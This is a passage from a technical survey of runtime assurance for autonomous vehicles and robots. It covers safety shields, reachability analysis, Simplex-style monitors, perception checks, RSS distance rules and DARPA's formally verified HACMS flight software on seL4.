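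A small version of the braking car shows how to compute a shield. The car's speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per tick. On each tick the agent can keep the speed or change it by one, and the car then moves at the resulting speed. It crashes if it moves further than the free cells in front of it. The computation starts with every state that is not a crash and repeatedly removes those from which every action leads to a crash or to a removed state. The first pass removes speed 3 with 0 or 1 free cells, because the car crashes even if it slows to 2, and speed 2 with no free cells, because it crashes even if it slows to 1. The second pass removes speed 3 with 2 free cells, because braking leads to speed 2 with none. The third pass removes nothing, so the computation ends, and speed 3 needs at least 3 free cells. The shield then blocks any action that leads to a crash or to a removed state.

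Rules that depend on earlier events need some memory. For "stop within five ticks of a warning", the computation adds a counter to the state and proceeds as before. The method needs a finite list of states and actions, so a system with continuous motion first needs a suitable finite approximation, as Phan and colleagues point out.

Phan and colleagues also found that correcting actions during training can have a drawback. They trained networks to balance a simulated pendulum, and in one version the training data replaced each unrecoverable action with the backup's safe one. When run without the backup, these networks proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 tests, after about 15 of 500 steps. Other networks were trained on data that kept the unsafe proposals and penalized them, although the proposals were never carried out. Those networks proposed no unrecoverable actions. One pendulum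 is limited evidence, but the explanation probably applies more widely, since training data that contains only corrected actions gives a network no examples of mistakes being penalized.

### The dimension problem

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability applies the shield's backward reasoning to continuous motion. For each state, it computes the smallest margin the system will have from the unsafe states as it moves, assuming the best possible controller and the worst possible disturbance. The states where this margin is not negative form the largest recoverable region any controller could have. That region can have any shape, and an ellipsoid covers only part of it.

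The margin is the solution of a partial differential equation, which programs normally solve on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, the braking car, which has two variables, needs 10,000 points. Six variables, such as a drone's position and velocity, need 100⁶ = 10¹² points, or 4 terabytes at 4 bytes each. In the model that Mehmood and colleagues used, a single F-16 has 16 variables and would need 10³² points. A computer a thousand times as powerful could handle only one or two more variables.

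Neural networks can represent h without a grid. Commonly, a learner proposes a network for h, often along with a controller, and a verifier searches for states where the conditions fail. Each failure goes into the training data and the process repeats. If the verifier searches the whole state space and finds no failures, the conditions are proved. But that search has the same scaling problem as computing h on a grid. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) note in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* that the computation needed to find or check a certificate grows exponentially with the number of variables.

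They propose checking the certificate during operation instead, and only where the system is about to go. If a simple check needs N points along one line, it needs about N^d to cover d dimensions, but a single trajectory is a line in any number of dimensions. At each step, their monitor computes a region containing every state the system could soon reach and verifies the conditions on h inside it. If the check fails, a backup takes over.

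The system keeps moving during verification, so the monitor must warn early enough for the backup to act. If the monitor observes the system every ε seconds and the backup needs H seconds to act, each check must look H + 2ε seconds ahead and finish within ε seconds. A car at 20 m/s takes 4 seconds to stop, so with observations every 0.1 seconds, each check would have to cover 4.2 seconds of driving and finish within 0.1 seconds. Henzinger and colleagues proved that a monitor meeting these conditions always warns in time, and they report little overhead in a case study of one satellite approaching another. The proof does not rule out frequent warnings, however. A badly trained certificate could fail repeatedly, and safety would then depend on the backup, which the certificate was supposed to make less important.

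### Larger safe regions for real machines

A cautious estimate of the recoverable region makes the backup controller take over too often. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, in *An Adaptive, Provable Correct Simplex Architecture* (2025), let the region grow during operation. Engineers first verify the backup controller from a limited set of states. When the advanced controller heads outside that set, the system runs a reachability computation from the new state and expands the region if the backup controller could recover from there. They applied this to simulated driving on a race track. Jäger and colleagues warn that such proofs on demand can miss their deadlines on small onboard computers.

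Jäger and colleagues did the slow computation in advance for a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 m of its planned path. The states from which a backup can recover depend on how sharply the path bends, so they computed a separate recoverable region for each narrow range of bends. In operation, the decision module combines only the regions for the bends just ahead. The robot has two backups, one that drives at up to 1 m/s and can recover from more states, and another that drives at up to 1.5 m/s. Each backup took about 100 minutes to verify on a laptop, for a model with only two state variables. Decisions during operation took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, well within the 50-millisecond control period.

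In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, the researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each of 1,000 runs per design. The robot never strayed more than 1 m, and looking one control period ahead was enough. The real robot behaved differently. This table gives its largest deviation from a circular path, over three different bends, while the researchers injected steering faults:

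| Lookahead | Slower backup | Faster backup | Both backups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 s | 11.4 m | 9.5 m | 10.8 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.7 m | 2.3 m | 2.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

With the lookahead the proof requires, the robot strayed as much as 11 m from its path. The equations leave out wheel slip and motor delay, so the real robot responds later than the model predicts. A longer lookahead made up for this, but the researchers found the right length by trial, so the real robot's safety rests on tests, not on the proof. They suggest including slip and delay in the offline verification. With a lookahead of 0.6 seconds, the same system guarded a neural network on an urban test track. Over three runs, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path, and the backups took over about once per run.

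### Many protected agents

A machine that is safe among stationary obstacles may not be safe among other machines like it. Suppose two cars drive towards each other at 20 m/s, and each treats the other as a stationary obstacle. Both monitors allow acceleration until the gap is 42.8 m, but each car needs 40 m to stop. If both brake at that point, each is still travelling at about 14 m/s when they collide. The cars are safe if each can always stop within its own half of the gap, which each can check using only its own speed and the distance between them.

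In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2021), Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues generalise this idea. Every agent runs its own Simplex system, and control barrier functions define both its baseline controller and its switching rule, so that safety in each local system implies safety for the whole group. They tested the design on flocking agents, ground rovers and a microgrid. Damare and colleagues point out that the paper also sketches a switching rule based on a Taylor series, but gives no proof and does not account for the approximation error.

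Black-Box Simplex handles groups with one central decision module that checks all the agents' plans together. This is practical for a fleet with a single operator and reliable communication, but less so for traffic, where the vehicles belong to different people.

Each added agent adds constraints, so an agent surrounded by neighbours may have no action that keeps it clear of all of them. Agents can also be safe but stuck. For example, two cars may stop nose to nose in a narrow street, where neither car's safety condition requires it to reverse. The distributed guarantee assumes that every agent runs the same protection. Most cars in ordinary traffic do not, so a protected car still needs a model of how the unprotected ones might move.

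## Safety monitors that depend on machine perception

A monitor that compares the distance to an obstacle with the stopping distance is reliable only if the distance it receives is accurate. Suppose the braking car is travelling at 20 m/s, and its camera system reports an obstacle 43 m away that is really 38 m away. The monitor lets the car accelerate because that requires only 42.8 m. Even if the brakes come on at the next check, a tenth of a second later, the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. If the camera system misses the obstacle, the monitor never brakes.

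Many machines get this distance from a neural network too large to verify, so designers look for a simpler measurement to catch the network's mistakes.

### An aircraft that taxis by camera

Collins Aerospace built an early demonstration with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. A neural network estimated from camera images how far an aircraft was from the centreline of a runway or taxiway, and a controller steered by that estimate. The safety requirement was that the aircraft stay on the pavement.

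Cofer, who led the Collins team, describes three conventional ways of estimating the same sideways error. The preferred method adds up GPS velocity readings. If GPS is missing or less accurate, an ordinary computer-vision program finds the painted line by its edges. The program's estimate also resets the GPS estimate. If neither is available, the system adds up readings from acceleration sensors. These come last because their errors grow faster. After a minute, a constant velocity error of 0.01 m/s puts the estimate off by 0.6 m, while a constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² puts it off by 18 m.

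A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then sets the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or stop, depending on where it is and where it would come to rest. The team generated both components from formal specifications, along with proofs that the components meet those specifications. Another monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data, and the system uses the result to determine when to resume after slowing or stopping.

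To test the design, the team deliberately trained networks poorly. One was trained only on morning images and tested at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and tested at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Because the faults were staged, the tests do not provide a failure rate. The proofs also do not cover the accuracy of the GPS or the line finder. The backup was unusually easy, because an aircraft on the ground can stop.

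In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann studied a similar task in a flight simulator, using a statistical model to choose informative test runs. They compared two networks, one of which had a small bias when the aircraft was on one side of the line. The other did better on that side but made large errors far out on the opposite side. Their monitor can switch to whichever network suits the current situation, or to a conventional fallback if neither does. It has to infer the situation from the aircraft's own signals because the true position is not available in operation.

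Boeing, whose test platform the Collins team used, has continued this work. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* on demonstrations of machine-learning taxi systems on a Cessna Caravan, as part of a project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency to establish what regulators should require of such software. Boeing (2025) described its taxi tests as a step towards trials at busier, more realistic airports.

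### Distance rules for traffic

A self-driving car has to deal with other drivers as well as with its own sensors. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of rules for this, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. They point out that no car can rule out every collision, since a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if its neighbour swerves into it. The goal of RSS is therefore that the car never causes a collision and makes up for reasonable mistakes by others. RSS is an attempt to express the legal duty of care in mathematics.

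The basic rule covers a car following another. The worst case is that the front car brakes hard while the rear car keeps accelerating until it reacts. Let v be the rear car's speed and w the front car's. The rear car takes ρ seconds to react, accelerates at no more than A in that time, and then brakes at B or more. The front car brakes at no more than F. The smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + Aρ²/2 + (v + Aρ)²/2B − w²/2F

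or zero if this comes out negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops. If the front car is stationary, the last term vanishes and the rule becomes the acceleration condition for the braking car, with ρ in place of T.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, A = 2 m/s², B = 5 m/s² and F = 8 m/s². The rear car needs 54 m to stop and the front car needs 25 m, so the safe gap is about 29 m. A car that treated every vehicle ahead as stationary would have to leave 54 m, which is hard to do in ordinary traffic.

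RSS applies a similar formula to sideways distance. Two cars are in danger only when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car that has closed in from behind must brake, and a car that is drifting sideways must stop drifting. Each car works out the limit that every neighbour places on it and obeys the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved by induction that if all cars on a multi-lane road respond this way, none collide. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the lengthwise rules, with separate theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and in opposite directions.

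### What the distance rules leave out

The theorem depends on the values chosen for other drivers. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops 5 m sooner, and the rear car hits it at about 7 m/s. A larger F makes this less likely but requires a longer gap between cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because setting them means deciding what a driver may assume about others.

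The rules also take the positions and speeds of other cars as given. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle sensing errors separately, with statistics. Their target is one death per billion hours of driving, and they propose to show that a system meets it with about 100,000 hours of recorded data. That much data is enough because they require at least two independent sensing systems to detect each object. If each system fails about once in 32,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in a billion. Showing a failure rate of one in 32,000 hours at 95% confidence takes some 95,000 hours without a failure.

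This argument holds only if the two systems fail independently. If 1% of each system's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as heavy spray, both fail together about once in three million hours. That is over 300 times the target rate, and 100,000 hours of data would probably not reveal it.

Some requirements have little to do with distance. Fortune reported that in November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. Whatever the cause, a car in an empty closed lane breaks no distance rule. Keeping it out takes a separate requirement not to enter closed roads, plus a way to recognise a closure from cones, signs or a parked police car. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82%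 fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, but that record does not show that they reliably stay out of closed roads.

### A detector simple enough to analyse

Bansal, Kim and colleagues, including Lui Sha, applied the Simplex idea to perception in *Perception Simplex* (2022). They looked at four fatal crashes of cars under automated control with public investigation reports. In three, the system had not detected a truck, trailer or crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person.

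To avoid a collision, a car needs the distance to an object and the stretch of road it blocks, but does not need to identify the object. There must be a limit on how much the car can overestimate the distance, while an underestimate only makes it more cautious. A simple detector can meet these requirements, and engineers can work out exactly when it will.

The detector in Perception Simplex uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser beams. It goes through each vertical column of laser points from the ground up, computes the slope of the line from one point to the next, and marks an obstacle when the slope changes by more than 10 degrees between steps. On a flat road the slope is zero. If two neighbouring beams hit an upright surface, the line between those points is vertical, so the slope goes from 0 to 90 degrees in at most two steps, and at least one step is a change of 45 degrees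 or more. The detector therefore finds every upright obstacle tall enough for two neighbouring beams to hit. Bansal and colleagues extended the analysis to sloping obstacles, sloping roads, objects that do not touch the ground and noisy readings. For the main lidar on Waymo's research cars, the minimum height for guaranteed detection is under half a metre at every distance up to 75 m.

That height determines a speed limit. If the detector is sure to see a given obstacle from D metres away, the car brakes at a, and the computer takes L seconds to respond, the highest safe speed is

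v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

which is the stopping condition solved for speed, with a correction for the delay. In the team's simulator the answer was 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h, for an obstacle 0.75 m high and brakes of 7.5 m/s². Working backwards, this corresponds to a D of only about 21 m, although the simulated lidar has a range of 100 m. The simulated lidar has half as many beams as the Waymo one, and its beams spread out with distance, so a low obstacle far away may fall between them.

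While the car is driving, the safety layer compares the obstacles found by the lidar detector with those found by the main driving software. If the software has missed an obstacle that the car could hit, the safety layer brakes.

The guarantee has conditions:

- The laser beams have to come back, which rules out smoke, heavy rain and some very reflective, dark or transparent surfaces.
- The obstacle has to be wide enough, about 17 cm at 75 m.
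- At least one beam has to hit the road in front of it.
- The obstacle has to be standing still or moving away.

By the team's rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. In haze, the simulated car's speed limit would fall to about 12 m/s. In dense fog, the range would be 1 m, which is shorter than the 3.9 m at which the lowest beam first meets the road, so there would be no guarantee at any speed. The analysis also covers only the step that separates ground from obstacles. The detector then filters noise and groups points into objects, and a fault in either step could still make it miss an obstacle.

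Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 were far enough away for the analysis to apply and posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 to detections. The researchers examined the other 163 by hand and concluded the detector had missed none. In 153 cases the label was larger than the object or out of place, and in 10 the detector had split one vehicle into two. This is encouraging, but many of the 7,565 are the same vehicle in successive frames, so there were far fewer independent tests.

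They also ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stopped vehicle at various speeds and distances. In a third of the runs, they prevented the main software from detecting the stopped vehicle. Below 17.71 m/s, the protected car did exactly as well as a car that braked from the first moment, the best possible result. Above that speed, it collided more often.

### Letting the monitor use learned output

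The safety layer in Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it may brake for a car parked safely to one side. A learned lane detector could prevent this, but safety standards forbid the part of a system that provides its safety guarantee from using output from unverified learned software. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) worked out when a designer can relax this rule.

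A diagram of the driving software uses arrows to show which components depend on which. The safety layer, which is meant to catch faults in the learned obstacle detector, may use another learned component only if no path of arrows connects that component and the detector in either direction. Lane detection meets this condition in this design, so if the obstacle detector fails and lane detection works, the safety layer still has correct information and the original guarantee holds. A component that feeds the obstacle detector does not qualify, because one fault there could make the detector fail and give the safety layer wrong information at the same time. The proof also excludes components that use the obstacle detector's results, since these would create a loop.

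The drawback of Synergistic Simplex is that it is riskier than Perception Simplex when lane and obstacle detection fail together, a case that neither design's guarantee covers. Suppose the lane fault has a 20% chance of causing an unsafe action by itself, the missed obstacle has a 50% chance, and the lane fault has a 40% chance of misleading the safety layer. The paper's formulas then give a risk of 60% with no safety layer, 20% with Perception Simplex and 36% with Synergistic Simplex.

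How often both fail together therefore matters, and the diagram does not show it. In the experiments, both outputs came from one end-to-end driving model that used the same camera and lidar data, so glare or an unfamiliar road could plausibly make both wrong.

With lane information, the safety layer brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores the rest. The team tested this in a driving simulator without other traffic, with ten runs per set-up, and made the learned driver miss a stationary obstacle each time:

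| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle beside the lane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned driver alone | Collided in all 10 | Finished the route in all 10 |
| Perception Simplex | Stopped safely in all 10 | Finished in 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex | Stopped safely in all 10 | Finished in 7 |

Ten runs is a small sample, but the difference between one and seven is unlikely to be due to chance. The protected cars that finished took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 seconds for the learned driver alone. In a separate simulator, the safety layer passed the location of the missed obstacle back to a planner, and the car steered around it in 29 of 39 runs.

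Ignoring everything beyond the neighbouring lane is reasonable only because the proof assumes that obstacles are stationary. A pedestrian running towards the road from that area would break the assumption. Bansal and colleagues describe crossing traffic as an open problem.

### Two driving stacks in one car

Carmakers have begun to put a learned driving system and a conventional one in the same vehicle. In January 2026 Nvidia announced that its driving software would ship in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, with an end-to-end learned model driving and a rule-based stack running in parallel as a safeguard. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the CES trade show that a separate evaluator chooses between them. The learned model drives when the evaluator computes high confidence that the model can handle the situation, and otherwise the rule-based stack takes over.

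This design resembles Simplex, but it switches based on confidence in the learned model, whereas Simplex switches based on whether the backup can still recover. That confidence is an estimate and can be high when the model is wrong. The design may well reduce crashes, but it provides a guarantee only if somebody proves one for the evaluator and the rule-based stack. The CLA's system is driver assistance, so a human driver remains responsible for catching what both stacks miss.

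### Statistical bounds on perception errors

When no simple detector exists, engineers can still measure how wrong a network tends to be, commonly with conformal prediction. Suppose they collect 999 camera readings with known true distances and record how much each reading overestimates the distance. They take the tenth largest error, say 3 m, as the bound. If the next reading comes from the same mix of conditions, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000, so the chance that it ranks in the top ten and exceeds 3 m is at most 1%. A monitor can then subtract 3 m from every reading. At 20 m/s, the braking car would need a reading of 45.8 m instead of 42.8 m before it accelerates.

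The method works for any network, but the bound still allows frequent large errors. A monitor that takes ten readings a second would get an error above 3 m about every ten seconds on average. Reducing the chance per reading to one in a billion would take about a billion calibration readings, so the problem of testing for rare failures remains.

The 1% is also an average over the calibration data. Suppose a tenth of the 999 readings were taken at night and included all ten of the largest errors. Then about one night reading in ten exceeds the bound, and a car that drives only at night has ten times the stated error rate. If none of the readings were taken in snow, the bound gives no guarantee in snow. The taxiing network trained only on morning images is an example of such a change in conditions. A new driving policy can also cause one, because the way a car moves affects what its cameras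 record.

Engineers can calibrate a separate bound for each kind of condition. This helps if the car can tell which condition it is in. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, an agenda from October 2026, recommends making such assumptions explicit so that a monitor can check them and tighten its limits when uncertainty grows. It treats calibrated thresholds as evidence about how a system behaves and warns against presenting them as formal guarantees. A change in conditions can remove the reason for trusting a threshold even if the system remains safe.

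### An agenda for vehicles with foundation models

The same agenda covers cars, drones and robots that use foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks such as language models. Xi Zheng, Ivan Ruchkin and 12 others developed it from a research seminar. They do not expect anyone to verify an entire general-purpose model soon, and argue that safe deployment should not have to wait for that.

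One research agenda proposes placing an explicit description of the scene between perception and planning. It would list objects, their positions and their relations, with the certainty of each entry and the conditions under which it holds. A component that cannot identify something should report "unknown" instead of guessing. Planners, tests and monitors would all use this description, and a verified controller would take over when its assumptions fail. Foundation models could also draft specifications, tests and monitors, but an independent checker would have to accept each draft before it was used. TARGET, a system the agenda cites, already turns written traffic rules into structured descriptions and then into simulated driving tests. This is one way to cover requirements such as road closures, which distance rules leave out.

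The most difficult part is ensuring that perception's description matches the world. If it leaves out a pedestrian, a planner can reason flawlessly and still hit the person. The lidar detector in Perception Simplex solves a small part of this problem, because its analysis shows which obstacles must appear in the description. It could detect a tall enough traffic cone but not interpret what a row of cones means, and that kind of interpretation is a large part of what foundation models add.

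The agenda also includes the problems of combining proofs, test results and statistical bounds into one claim about a whole vehicle, and of keeping that claim valid when the model or the surroundings change. If a new version of a component still meets its written contract, engineers might need to recheck only the parts that depend on what changed.

The agenda's timetable starts with tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as translating code or verifying small guardrail models. It then moves to whole perception and planning pipelines, and then to vehicles that regulators can certify along with their monitors and backups. Only after those stages would researchers try to verify larger parts of the foundation models themselves, starting with models that work in narrow, well-specified domains. The agenda reports no experiments of its own, so how far this approach can go beyond lidar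 and stationary obstacles is still unknown.

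## Formally verified flight software in DARPA's HACMS programme

A monitor or a verified backup works only if the computer runs it as written. An attacker who gets into a vehicle's software could rewrite the monitor, feed it false readings or switch it off. In 2015 two security researchers remotely hacked a Jeep Cherokee while a reporter was driving it on a highway, and disabled its transmission. The demonstration led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles.

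DARPA ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme from 2012 to 2017 to find out whether developers could prove a vehicle's software free of whole classes of exploitable flaw. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), DARPA assumed that attackers know everything about the system, including its source code, but have no physical access to it, and that the hardware works correctly. The programme concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker can use them against many vehicles at once.

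The two aircraft were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself but carries a safety pilot in tests. Each has a mission computer, which handles the radio and camera, and a flight computer, which controls flight. DARPA first hired professional hackers, the Red Team, to attack the original versions. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. They needed less than an hour to hack the helicopter.

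### The design

Many attacks exploit memory errors. If a program copies a message into a space that is too short, the message overwrites whatever comes next, and an attacker can write the message so that this gives them control of the machine. The HACMS team therefore rewrote critical components in Ivory, a restricted programming language that compiles to C. Ivory has no null pointers or arithmetic on memory addresses, and its arrays have fixed lengths, so programmers cannot write most of these errors. Ivory does not guarantee that a program is correct, however, and a navigation routine without memory errors can still fly to the wrong place.

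Underneath the components on the mission computer is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that must run with full control of the hardware. Programs on seL4 can use memory, devices and communication channels only through capabilities, which are tokens that combine a reference to an object with a set of rights over it. The central theorem about seL4 is functional correctness:

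behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours of the specification

This holds whatever programs run on top, including malicious ones. It also means that researchers can prove a security property about the specification, which is shorter and simpler than the code, and carry the result over to the code. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes two such properties. Under authority confinement, no component gains more rights than the system's access policy gives it. Under integrity, no component can change data without the policy's permission. Under a third property, confidentiality, no component can read data without permission.

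On the quadcopter, these theorems limit what a hacked camera program can do. The camera software runs on Linux inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that seL4 treats as one component. The virtual machine has no capability for the memory that holds the encryption keys or for the link to the flight computer. Authority confinement means it can never acquire these capabilities, and integrity means it cannot alter the components that have them. It can send data out only through a narrow channel for passing on the positions of objects in the picture. Commands reach the flight computer only through a component that checks that they came from the ground station. Even malicious camera software therefore cannot reach flight control, provided that the checking component works and its encryption is sound.

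Other properties depend on several components together. The helicopter follows a NATO protocol that gives ground stations different levels of control. Level 3 covers the camera, and steering the aircraft requires level 4. The team described the software in an architecture model, which lists the components and every channel between them, and gave each component a contract. The authentication component must forward only messages that decrypt and authenticate correctly, and the level manager must apply the protocol's rules about who may command what. The team then used a tool called AGREE to prove from the contracts alone that a navigation command gets through only when the current level is 4.

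This kind of proof remains manageable because AGREE uses only the components' contracts, not their code. Developers check separately, by automated proof or by testing, that each component meets its contract. The system proof assumes that components communicate only through the channels in the model, and seL4 enforces this at run time. Another tool, Trusted Build, generates the system's configuration and connecting code from the same model, so that the aircraft runs the design that the team analysed.

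### The attacks

After each of three 18-month phases, the Red Team got the new versions along with all their documents and source code. The team spent six weeks trying to break into the first rebuilt quadcopter over the radio and failed.

The second phase was a much harder test because the Red Team started with administrator rights inside the Linux virtual machine, as if an earlier attack had already succeeded, and could run any code there. Fisher and colleagues report that the team still could not get out of the virtual machine or disrupt the flight of either vehicle. In one test, the team attacked from inside the quadcopter during flight and destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying.

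A demonstration in April 2017 compared two versions of the quadcopter's software. The unprotected version had a security hole, and the attackers got from the camera's virtual machine into the rest of the memory and replaced the encryption keys. They sent the operator a picture of a skull and landed the aircraft in "hostile territory". In the protected version, the same attack reached only blank memory. The attackers then started a program that copies itself until the computer runs out of resources. This crashed only the virtual machine, which the operator restarted by radio within seconds.

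The helicopter's final test was in February 2017, with a safety pilot on board. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) describes the two attacks. In the first, a tiny computer plugged into the data recorder's USB socket emulated a keyboard and repeatedly sent the camera commands to fold away. The attack worked on the original software, but on the new version the malicious code could not get out of the data recorder's partition.

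The second attack came from the camera software, and isolation alone could not have stopped it. In one flight mode the helicopter circles whatever point its camera is aimed at, so the camera legitimately influences the route. The simulated malware reported a point outside the permitted area. A geofence, which is a form of runtime assurance, stopped the attack. This monitor compares the helicopter's position and velocity with a fixed boundary and makes the helicopter circle inside when it is about to cross. seL4 protects the geofence from tampering.

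The Red Team found no exploitable vulnerability in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. Its final report called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack" (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018, *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*). This is strong evidence of security, because the attackers had every advantage except physical access. But *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) points out that the result does not prove security and only indicates that the assumptions are realistic.

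### What the proofs covered

The strength of the evidence varied from one part of the system to another:

| Part | Evidence | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| seL4 | Machine-checked proofs of correctness and isolation | Hardware faults, start-up code, leaks through timing |
| Ivory components | The language excludes memory errors | Whether the compiler is correct and the program does the right thing |
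| Architecture model | Automated proofs about how the system handles messages | Whether components encode messages correctly and run without interrupting each other |
| Trusted Build | Proofs for the code that passes messages between components on seL4 | The rest of the tool |
| Helicopter's flight computer | Ivory code for following waypoints and for input and output | A commercial operating system and the innermost control loop |

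No single theorem connects these rows. Klein and colleagues say the step from the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole aircraft is informal, though they think a complete proof is feasible.

The kernel proofs also depend on the processor. The full set covered ARMv7 chips. For the ARM version that uses hardware support for virtual machines, the team had proved functional correctness but not yet the other properties. The helicopter's mission computer had an Intel processor, and the 2017 paper lists the proof for Intel's 64-bit chips as close to completion, so the helicopter flew on a closely related version of the kernel rather than the fully verified one.

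Some gaps were deliberate. Cofer and colleagues assume that an authorised user may give any order, including one that destroys the aircraft. The proofs therefore concern who sent a command and whether it is well formed, and a foolish flight plan from the right ground station passes every check. An attacker who steals an operator's identity can also give any order. Jamming was outside the guarantee because nobody can stop an enemy from transmitting, so the team could only specify what the aircraft does when it loses contact.

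### The cost of seL4

seL4 is usually said to have taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. Designing and writing the kernel took only about two person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed seL4, says the proof covers about 7,500 of those lines and leaves out the start-up code.

Gernot Heiser, one of the developers, considers the summary misleading. In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on the blog microkerneldude, he notes that people wrote 165,000 of the lines and software generated the rest. Nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, which leaves 11 for seL4 itself. Later proofs of security and of the compiled program raised the seL4 figure to 18. Klein and colleagues compare the total of 20, including the two for design and code, with six person-years for a similar kernel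 that has no proof. They estimate that the strictest conventional certification would have taken more than 45 person-years.

Most of this work went into invariants. The team proved more than 150, such as that a reference to a thread always leads to a real thread, and every kernel operation must preserve them all. A kernel with twice as many operations and twice as many invariants therefore has four times as many combinations to check. In one case, a change to less than 5% of the code broke assumptions that other parts relied on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort.

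In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (2015), Matichuk, Murray and colleagues studied 15,018 proved statements from seL4 and two other large projects. They found that the length of a proof grew with the square of the length of the statement it proves. Proof length therefore depends more on the size of the specification than on the size of the code. The rule is rough, though. Heiser lists another verified kernel, CertiKOS, whose specification is less than a third as long as seL4's but whose proof is more than half as long.

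If the square rule holds, splitting a system into ten independent parts cuts the total proof to about a tenth, because each part needs a hundredth of the original proof. CompCert, a verified C compiler that took three person-years, benefits from this because it translates programs in more than ten separate passes, each with its own proof. A microkernel is hard to split this way because almost every part affects every other part. Heiser doubted in 2025 that automatic solvers would soon verify anything as complex as seL4, but language models have since begun to write such proofs, as a later section describes.

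### Why a small proof was enough

The helicopter's original mission software had 87,000 lines of C++, ten times as many as seL4's C code, and ran on Linux, which is far larger. Based on the effort seL4 took, verifying the 87,000 lines would take about 200 person-years if effort grew in proportion to code size, and 2,000 if it grew with the square of code size.

HACMS avoided this by verifying the isolation between programs instead of the programs themselves. Klein and colleagues describe converting an existing system in stages. Engineers first run all the old software in one virtual machine on seL4, which by itself adds no security. Next they divide it among several virtual machines connected by restricted communication channels. They then rewrite the critical parts as small components that run directly on seL4, and finally assess the system as a whole. On the helicopter, the camera software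 and the data recorder stayed on Linux, while the team rebuilt the parts that handle commands and flight. Boeing's engineers did most of the work, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

The kernel proof has to be done only once, since the same theorems apply to each new system built on a verified version. Klein and colleagues estimate that the proof work for a further system that suits the method would take weeks instead of years.

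The method suits systems whose safety depends on keeping components apart. Klein and colleagues expect diminishing returns when a property depends on many large trusted components, or when the architecture changes during operation. A neural network that drives a car is a difficult case because it needs access to the steering and brakes. Isolation can still protect a monitor that checks the network's commands, as it protected the geofence, but engineers must design that monitor and show that it works.

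### seL4 in vehicles since HACMS

DARPA also applied the technology to ground vehicles, including autonomous trucks, and funded studies of its use in satellites and small military robots. The British Safeguarded AI programme, covered in a later section, cites HACMS as a precedent.

The clearest commercial use of seL4 is in Chinese electric cars. NIO's *seL4 in Software Defined Vehicles* (2024) describes SkyOS-M, a seL4-based version of the carmaker's operating system, which went into the ONVO L60, a family car from one of its sub-brands. NIO also lists a version that uses seL4 to run virtual machines. By September 2025, SkyOS was in cars from all three of NIO's brands, according to ChinaEVHome's *NIO’s SkyOS Awarded as Global NEV Innovation Technology* (2025). *Refreshed ONVO L60 Features SkyOS Operating System and Shenji Chip* (myzaker, 2026) reports that a refreshed L60 with SkyOS went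 on sale in June 2026.

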